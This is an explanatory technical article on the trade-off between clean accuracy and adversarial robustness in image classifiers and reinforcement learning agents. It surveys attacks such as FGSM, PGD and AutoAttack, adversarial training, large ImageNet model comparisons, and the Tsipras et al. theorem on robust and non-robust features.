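# The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in classifiers, and whether it holds for reinforcement learning agents

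## Accuracy, robustness and three meanings of "trade-off"

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier may label nearly every ordinary test picture correctly and still fail on a copy with changes too slight for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast method for making adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and many papers on attacks and defences followed.

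Classifiers hardened against attack usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and some evidence suggests that, even among unhardened classifiers, the more accurate ones are easier to fool. This is why people speak of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Reinforcement learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error to play a game or control a robot. Do the training methods that bring in more reward also produce agents that fail more easily? The answer depends a good deal on what "robust" and "trade-off" mean, since both words have several uses.

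### Classifiers and the perturbation budget

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes such as cats and trucks, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the list contains 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function f that turns the list x into a label f(x). Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures for which f(x) is the true label y.

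Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them. This only makes sense with a limit on the attacker. The attacker adds a list of changes δ to the picture, and the size of δ may not exceed the perturbation budget ε. There are two common ways to measure that size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may do this to all 3,072 values at once.
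- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add them up, take the root. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move one value by half its range, or spread the change evenly and move every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by a little over 2 steps out of 255.

A robust accuracy is therefore meaningless without its norm and budget. Moving every value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can't make a change that large, so robust accuracies for the two budgets aren't comparable. The budget must also be small enough that the picture keeps its true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, so no classifier can do well.

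A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if f(x + δ) = y for every permitted δ. Leaving the picture unchanged (δ = 0) is always permitted, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the same inequality in terms of error rates.

### How the attacks work

Most attacks exploit how people train classifiers. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the true label y little weight. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the input x to raise the loss.

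The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives for every value the direction in which the loss rises, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Such tiny changes can matter because their effects add up across inputs. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. FGSM moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, so the score shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96m, as much as if the attacker had pushed 96 inputs across their entire range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like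 weighted sums locally for the attack to work on them too. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

FGSM buys speed at the price of strength, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

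Here Π stands for projection. After each step, the attacker moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks at a budget of 8/255, and it labelled 56.1% of pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

The network was the same each time, which shows that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed, and a weak test makes a model look more robust than it is, which has been a serious problem in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a standard test suite that needs no tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that choose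 their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%. This is partly because a very confident network can have a loss gradient of almost exactly zero, which leaves a gradient-based attacker with no direction to follow. One network kept 79.67% accuracy against PGD with the usual loss, but only 41.16% against PGD with a loss that confidence doesn't flatten. Anyone who trusted only the first result would have concluded that the network was nearly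 as robust as it was accurate (its clean accuracy was 81.30%), and that the trade-off had disappeared. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, so even its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Training against the attacker

The most durable defence so far is adversarial training: alter the training pictures so that the model fails on them, then train on the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

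min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the changed picture instead of the original. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so in practice a few steps of PGD are used to approximate the solution. For the CIFAR-10 network above, that meant 7 steps of 2/255 each, from a random starting point, for every picture on every pass through the data.

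The formula has no separate term for accuracy on unaltered pictures, which counts only because δ = 0 is one of the changes the model has to withstand.

### Agents, and what an attacker can do to them

A classifier makes one prediction per input, while a reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on s and a. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, written π(a|s) for the probability of each action. The return is the total reward over an episode, though theoretical work usually gives later rewards slightly less weight. In the video game Pong, the observation might be the last few frames of the screen, the actions are paddle movements, and the return is the agent's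 points minus the opponent's. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

In most of this literature, the attacker changes only the agent's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that receives a false GPS reading. The car's actual position doesn't change, but it steers by the false one. In Pong, the attacker changes pixels on the agent's screen without affecting the ball's path. The perturbation budget works as it does for images. An agent's clean return is the total reward it collects without interference, and its attacked return is the total reward it collects while its observations are under attack.

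FGSM can be applied to reinforcement learning agents with one adjustment. A game frame has no true label, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the agent's preferred action as correct and changed the pixels to make that action less likely. On Atari games, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the frame in that format would erase the change.

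However, making an agent abandon its preferred action does not necessarily reduce its reward the most, because some wrong actions are harmless and others ruin the rest of the episode. The strongest attacker would plan ahead to minimise the return, which is harder than fooling a classifier on one image. Returns measured under attack are therefore at least as sensitive to the choice of attack as robust accuracy is, and a weak attack likewise makes the agent look more robust than it is.

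### Three claims called a trade-off

The cross-model trade-off is the claim that, among undefended models (those trained in the ordinary way, with no measure against attack), the ones with higher clean accuracy or clean return are less robust. The evidence comes from testing many models under the same attacks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), for example, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers. For agents, the usual comparison is between training algorithms. Many of these are policy-gradient algorithms, which improve a policy by following an estimate of how the expected return changes with the policy's parameters. They differ in algorithmic complexity, which here means how much they add to that basic method, not their running time or network size. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) reports that agents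 trained with A2C, a fairly plain algorithm, tended to be relatively more robust in Atari games than agents trained with the more elaborate PPO. This evidence is correlational. The models differ in design, size and age as well as in accuracy, and any of these could explain the differences in robustness.

The right way to measure how much clean accuracy or clean return a model loses when it is trained to be robust is to compare two models with the same architecture, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained against an attacker. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which is 7.9 points lower. Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench* that papers on defences almost never report results for the same model without the defence, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence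 lowered it by 2 points or 10.

Robust training doesn't always lower clean performance, either. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced an MNIST network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, but they trained only against FGSM, a weak attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against PGD, its clean accuracy fell slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8%. For reinforcement learning agents, Zhang and colleagues report that their own form of robust training raised the clean return in several environments.

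A much stronger claim is that the trade-off is unavoidable, meaning that no classifier or policy for a given task can be both as accurate and as robust as possible. Experiments on trained models can't establish this, because a better model that nobody has found might do both. Establishing it requires a proof, which needs a task with a known mathematical description. Such proofs exist for constructed tasks. Zhao summarises the standard one, which uses a task where many weak clues together give high accuracy but a small perturbation can reverse all of them. The proof doesn't show whether photographs resemble the constructed task. Refuting the claim for a given task is simpler in principle, since one model that achieves both is enough.

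These claims are easy to confuse. Robust training can reduce clean performance even on a task with no unavoidable trade-off, because there was too little data, the network was too small or the search for good parameters got stuck. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe such a case for agents in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. In their setting, where the attacker may only make changes that leave the best action the same, the policy with the highest clean return is also the most robust one. Yet the agents they trained against an attacker on four simulated robots had 32% to 72% less clean return than undefended agents.

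### Absolute and relative robustness

Even when these claims are kept separate, whether there is a trade-off can depend on how robustness is measured. Suppose agent A earns a return of 1,000 without interference and 400 under attack, while agent B earns 500 and 300. Attacked return is an absolute measure of robustness, and by that measure A is more robust. A also has the higher clean return, so there is no trade-off. Relative robustness is attacked return divided by clean return, and by that measure B is more robust, because it keeps 60% of its return while A keeps 40%. The agent with the higher clean return is now the less robust one, which is the cross-model trade-off.

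This happens in real experiments. Li and colleagues trained two agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and tested them with an attack called Critic. The table shows these agents beside the two invented ones.

| Agent | Clean return | Attacked return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| B (invented) | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| HalfCheetah, undefended | 5,048 | 3,281 | 65% |
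| HalfCheetah, trained against an attacker | 1,412 | 1,359 | 96% |

The robustly trained agent keeps nearly all of its reward under attack, though the undefended agent still earns more than twice as much. But under the most damaging attack in the same experiment, the undefended agent's reward falls to −213 while the robustly trained agent still earns 1,079, so robust training does better both in reward kept and in reward earned.

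Attacked return is the more useful measure when an agent will be deployed where attacks are likely. Relative robustness is more useful for measuring how much of an agent's skill depends on details that an attacker can change, but it has two weaknesses. First, an agent that ignores its observations and acts at random keeps 100% of its return, because changing the observations doesn't affect its actions. Second, the ratio depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and an agent whose score drops from 10 to 5 keeps 50%. If 21 is added to every score so that the scale starts at zero, the same agent drops from 31 to 26 and keeps 84%.

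Papers differ in which measure they report. Li and colleagues define robustness as the relative loss. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that control simulated robots from camera images, divides each agent's scores under attack by the same fixed constant, so its measure is absolute. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends comparing reward with and without attack alongside the raw figures. This seems sensible, because readers can calculate either measure from the two returns.

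Classifiers have the same ambiguity. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates robustness against the true label (is the answer still correct after the change?) from robustness against the model's own prediction (is the answer still the same?). Liu warns that mixing definitions like these has produced claims that only seem to contradict each other. A classifier that calls every picture a cat never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the second sense, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

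Robustness can also be measured without a fixed budget, by finding the smallest change that flips the label of each picture the classifier gets right. The larger these changes are on average, the more robust the model. Su and colleagues measured their 18 classifiers this way. They left out pictures that a model had already mislabelled, so its mistakes on unaltered pictures don't lower its score. In that respect, their measure is closer to relative robustness than to robust accuracy.

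## Eighteen ImageNet classifiers compared

The best-known evidence for the trade-off across models comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Until 2017, research groups competed in a regular challenge to classify these photographs, and their networks became steadily more accurate. Su and colleagues asked whether the networks had also become easier to fool.

### The networks and the measurements

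The 18 undefended networks come from seven families. The oldest is AlexNet (2012), with 8 layers. Two VGG networks (2014) follow the same plan with 16 and 19 layers. The sample also includes five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets and three MobileNets, which are small networks for phones. The newest family has one network, NASNet (2017), designed by an automated search. Clean accuracy ranges from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet.

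Su and colleagues attacked every network with images from the same random sample of 1,000. The attacker knew the network completely and, in the main experiments, had to make it output one particular wrong label, drawn at random. This is harder than causing just any mistake. They used four attacks:

- FGSM, the one-step attack.
- I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps and is close to PGD.
- The C&W attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which looks for a successful change with the smallest possible ℓ2 length.
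- EAD-L1, a variant of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes.

Success rates were a poor way to rank the networks. FGSM produced the chosen label in fewer than 3% of cases, while C&W and EAD-L1 succeeded almost every time on almost every network. Requiring the wrong label to win by a wide margin makes the attack harder, but the resulting ranking is misleading because the margin is measured in raw scores, whose range differs between networks. With a wide margin, C&W almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160, even though it was one of the easiest networks to fool with small changes.

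The main measure is therefore distortion, the size of the smallest change that fools the network, which Su and colleagues found by adjusting the strength of each attack. For 100 of the images, they also computed a CLEVER score, a statistical estimate of a lower bound on the change needed to fool the network. This score doesn't depend on any particular attack.

Each average leaves out the images that the network already mislabelled, so a less accurate network is tested on easier images than a more accurate one. This alone could make less accurate networks look robust. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly, and found the same trend.

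### The scaling law

Six of the networks lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier: no other network in the sample beats them on both accuracy and distortion. Su and colleagues fitted a line to these six. For I-FGSM, with pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

ℓ∞ distortion = 0.029 · ln(classification error) + 0.062

where the classification error is 1 minus the clean accuracy. Because of the logarithm, what counts is the ratio between two error rates. Halving the error always lowers the distortion by about 0.02, or 5 brightness steps out of 255, whether the error falls from 40% to 20% or from 30% to 15%. The last column of the table comes from this formula and not from separate measurements of each network.

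| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ distortion on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.9% | 9.6/255 |
| VGG 19 | 2014 | 71.1% | 6.6/255 |
| VGG 16 | 2014 | 71.5% | 6.5/255 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 2016 | 77.8% | 4.7/255 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 80.4% | 3.8/255 |
| NASNet | 2017 | 82.7% | 2.8/255 |

The C&W distortions and the CLEVER scores also fall as accuracy rises, but by different amounts. On the fitted lines, AlexNet is about 3.4 times as robust as NASNet under I-FGSM, roughly seven times as robust under C&W and only twice as robust by CLEVER score. Part of the C&W gap may come from how Su and colleagues adjusted for image size. They divided each ℓ2 distortion by the number of pixels because the networks take images of different sizes. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distortion grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so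 dividing by the full number makes networks that take larger images look less robust than they are.

NASNet mislabels about 17 ordinary pictures in 100 and VGG 16 about 28, but forcing a chosen label takes a change of only about 2.8 brightness steps for NASNet, compared with about 6.5 for VGG 16. This difference would matter if attackers could change pixels by 4 steps but not by 7, but few real attackers face such a limit. Both changes are hard to see, and an attacker who only wants some wrong label needs an even smaller one. Choosing the older VGG 16 therefore sacrifices a good deal of accuracy for very little security. Someone who expects attacks would do better with a network trained to resist them.

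### Architecture, size and depth

Networks off the frontier don't follow the line, so a network can have low accuracy without being robust. MobileNet-0.50-160 has a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but it was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure, while AlexNet was the most robust.

Size doesn't explain the difference well either. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but the fitted line predicts twice the distortion for AlexNet. Su and colleagues found that models in the same family had similar robustness even when their sizes differed widely, and concluded that architecture matters more than size.

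Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, the deeper networks needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool them. They were also generally more accurate. ResNet-v2, for example, improves from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. So when the architecture stayed roughly the same, accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness rose together, contrary to the scaling law. The downward trend in robustness comes from comparing different families.

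Architecture also matters when an attacker can't inspect the target network and instead builds adversarial examples on another network, hoping that they transfer. Su and colleagues tried this on all 306 ordered pairs of networks. Examples made on one ResNet with I-FGSM fooled other ResNets almost every time, and the same held within the DenseNet and VGG families. Most examples worked much less well outside their own family, but those made on VGG networks transferred well to all the other networks. Transfer could also be one-sided, as examples made on VGG 16 often fooled Inception-v2, but not the other way round. A network's risk from these attacks therefore depends heavily on which networks the attacker uses to build the examples, and its accuracy is a poor guide to that risk.

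### From correlation to trade-off

Su and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that there is "a clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness". The line slopes downwards partly because of how they chose the six networks. A more accurate network on a Pareto frontier must be less robust than its neighbour, because otherwise the neighbour wouldn't be on the frontier. Even points scattered at random have a frontier that slopes downwards. The informative findings are that no single network was best at both, and that the six lie close to a logarithmic curve.

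The 18 classifiers also provide fewer than 18 independent observations. If members of a family resemble each other, the study effectively compares about seven designs, too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the many other differences between them.

Tracking one network as it trains gives a cleaner comparison, because the architecture and the data stay fixed. *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for small networks tested with PGD. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet improved from 70.4% clean accuracy after one pass through the data to 86.9% after 50, while its robust accuracy fell from 10.7% to 1.5%. The other two CIFAR-10 networks also ended up more accurate and less robust. This is better evidence for a trade-off than the comparison between families, but the pattern isn't uniform. The ResNet gained on both measures between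 the first and fifth passes, when its robust accuracy rose to 14.2%. On MNIST, two of three networks finished with higher clean and robust accuracy than they had after one pass, and the third lost robustness. The paper argues that the trade-off is intrinsic to neural networks, but the MNIST results are hard to reconcile with a trade-off that appears in every case.

### Newer and larger comparisons

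The scaling law's fitted line reaches zero at an error of about 12%, which implies that a network with 88% clean accuracy should be fooled without any change to the image. Networks have since reached that accuracy, so this prediction can be tested.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to recent transformers. They measured each model's relative robustness by attacking it with FGSM and PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, dividing its accuracy under each attack by its clean accuracy, and taking the geometric mean of the two ratios. More accurate models tended to be more robust by this measure, with a rank correlation of +0.44 across all the models (+1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones).

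| Model | Clean accuracy | Share of accuracy kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 4% |
| VGG 16 | 72% | 2% |
| ResNet50 | 76% | 3% |
| ViT-b/16 | 81% | 18% |
| SwinV2-b | 86% | 26% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87% | 28% |
| EVA02-B/14 | 88% | 21% |

Neither the choice of measure nor the adversarially trained models in the collection explain the reversal. Dividing by clean accuracy counts against the more accurate models, and the adversarially trained models lower the correlation because they are less accurate but much more robust.

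These results show that the trend didn't continue beyond the old networks. The trend line would give ConvNeXtV2-B a distortion of less than 1/255, yet that model keeps more than a quarter of its accuracy at 8/255. The results don't refute the measurements on the old networks. AlexNet, VGG 16 and ResNet50 all fail on nearly every picture at 8/255, so testing only at that size can't show which of them would have survived a smaller change.

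It is less certain how much of this newer robustness is real. When Hesse and colleagues also tested the models with AutoAttack, nearly all those without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy, and the average relative robustness of the whole collection fell from 0.20 to 0.04. They report that every statistically significant correlation kept its direction, but the differences are now between small numbers. In a matched comparison of 11 architectures, the ordinary versions scored 0.04 under AutoAttack and the adversarially trained versions scored 0.68.

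Weaker attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. The A1 training recipe, which combines long training, a different loss and heavy data augmentation, raised the average robustness of 19 architectures from 0.12 to 0.47 under FGSM and PGD, and their accuracy by about a point. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the same networks' robustness rose only from 0.03 to 0.05. Hesse and colleagues suggest that A1 moves the boundaries between classes further from the images, but given the small gain under AutoAttack, most of the improvement under FGSM and PGD probably came from making gradient attacks less effective.

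The matched comparisons gave mixed results. Sixteen transformers trained on ImageNet were less accurate on average than versions trained on a larger dataset (81% against 84%), but more robust (0.21 against 0.17, and 0.09 against 0.05 under AutoAttack). Convolutional networks, the older type, gained accuracy from the larger dataset without losing robustness.

Smaller recent studies also have mixed results. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes four undefended networks trained the same way on 100 ImageNet classes. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate (83.3%) and the most robust, with 57.5% robust accuracy at a small ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A version of VGG 16 was nearly as accurate (82.5%) but the least robust (41.4%). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared two models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision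 had lower clean accuracy than LLaVA-1.5 and lost less of it under PGD. This agrees with the older trend, but it is only one pair of models, and the less accurate model had less accuracy to lose.

### Natural changes in the pictures

Images can also change without an attack, for instance because they come from a new source or show objects from unusual angles. Higher accuracy helps much more consistently with these changes than with attacks. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them trained in the ordinary way. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, contains new images collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's original test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied scenes.

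All the ordinary models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, but those that did better on the original test also did better on the new one. When both axes are rescaled, a straight line fits their accuracies on the two tests almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). For ObjectNet r² is 0.95, and for two sets of video frames it is 0.95 and 0.83.

A model can therefore score well on new pictures simply because it is a better classifier. Taori and colleagues separate this from robustness by asking how far a model lies above the line:

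effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − accuracy the line predicts from the original test set

Changing the architecture barely moved models off the line, although it greatly affected adversarial robustness in Su and colleagues' study. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. For example, one network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line.

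Later work is consistent with this. Among Hesse and colleagues' 326 models, clean accuracy had a rank correlation of +0.35 with the share of accuracy kept on five unusual datasets, including sketches and silhouettes. They say this confirms a link reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on visible alterations such as geometric masks, blur and changes of artistic style. Each tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of about 13 points in the share of correctly labelled pictures that the models mislabelled once altered. For each tenfold increase in training data, the drop was about 3 points. The study didn't relate these results to clean accuracy. Larger models in the sample also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap.

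Resistance to natural change and resistance to attack are largely separate. Among models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found practically no correlation (r = −0.05) between effective robustness to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs.

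## A constructed task on which no classifier is both accurate and robust

Only a proof about a fully specified task can show that a trade-off is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built such a task and proved that any classifier with nearly perfect accuracy on its unaltered inputs must fail almost completely under attack.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

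The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean only 0.03 away from zero and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label just 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the random variation. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

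An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06, twice η, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves the mean of each from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average is then centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature still gets 95%, because a change of 0.06 can't change the sign of +1 or −1. The best possible combination of the two kinds of feature raises clean accuracy to 99.95%, but its accuracy falls to about 0.6% under the same attack.

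### The theorem and its proof

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 percentage points.

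| Clean accuracy | Ceiling on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 2.6% |

The proof only needs the attack described above. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

clean error = p·A + (1 − p)·B

Suppose the label is +1 and the strong feature is right. After the attack, the weak features follow exactly the distribution they would have if the label were −1. To the classifier, this input looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. Whatever it answers, it is right about one of these and wrong about the other. So on attacked inputs whose strong feature is right, its accuracy is B, the rate at which it errs on the unaltered look-alikes. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked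 inputs whose strong feature is wrong is A. Since another attack might do more damage,

robust accuracy ≤ p·B + (1 − p)·A

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + p·B. Because p ≥ 1/2, this is at least p·B + (1 − p)·A, and the theorem follows.

The factor of 19 arises because the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 95% of attacked inputs but only 5% of unaltered ones. A classifier that relies on the weak features when they conflict with the strong one gains a little accuracy on unaltered inputs and loses nearly all its accuracy on attacked ones.

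The argument applies to any type of classifier, however much data it learned from. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the ceiling exactly. It has A = 0 and B = 1, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

A second theorem covers a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on this task, with p at most 0.975 and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, so clean and robust accuracy both equal p. When p is 0.95, adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by 4 or 5 points and raises robust accuracy by about 94 points.

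### How strong the attacker must be

The result depends on a budget large enough to reverse the weak features. With smaller budgets, the averaging classifier does much better:

| ℓ∞ budget | Averaging the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.01, averaging is more accurate than the strong feature both with and without an attack, so there is no trade-off between the two. But a budget of 0.06 is still small compared with the features' natural variation of 1, and the attacker needs even less when there are more features. With a million weak features, η = 0.003 is enough for 99.87% clean accuracy, and an attack with a budget of 0.006 reduces that to 0.13%.

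The trade-off depends just as much on the norm that limits the attacker. Moving 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a change of ℓ2 length 6, whereas a change only slightly longer than 1 flips the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can shift the average of the weak features by only 0.01, which leaves the averaging classifier at 97.7% accuracy. Against ℓ2 attacks of any size, averaging is both more accurate and more robust than relying on the strong feature, so the unavoidable trade-off is specific to this task and to attackers whose limit applies to each feature separately.

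### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with photographs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. If some of these patterns are so faint that small changes can reverse them, a network that uses them becomes more accurate but easier to fool. Adversarial training would then lower accuracy because it stops the network from using these patterns.

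*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formalized this idea. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes y·f(x + δ) as small as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the constructed task, the attack lowers the average for the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.84, and for each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03.

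Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features by training networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A person might see an ordinary dog labelled "cat", and the small alteration was the only systematic link between picture and label. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

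In a harder version, the new label depended on the true class, so all dogs might be labeled as cats and all cats as deer. Visible features now consistently indicated the wrong label, and a network that learned them would get almost every test picture wrong.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
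| Altered, new label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures and help to classify them. One objection is that the alterations might also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this contributes a small amount of accuracy in the random version, but it is a much less likely explanation for the harder version, where the original visible features reduce the network's accuracy.

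The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

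Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on these scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Such examples seem to exploit flaws in one network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

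How common these bugs are depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked an undefended network and checked how much each successful example changed the outputs of four sister networks. The share of examples that hardly affected the sister networks fell from about 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 to 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the attack mostly works by changing features that the networks share.

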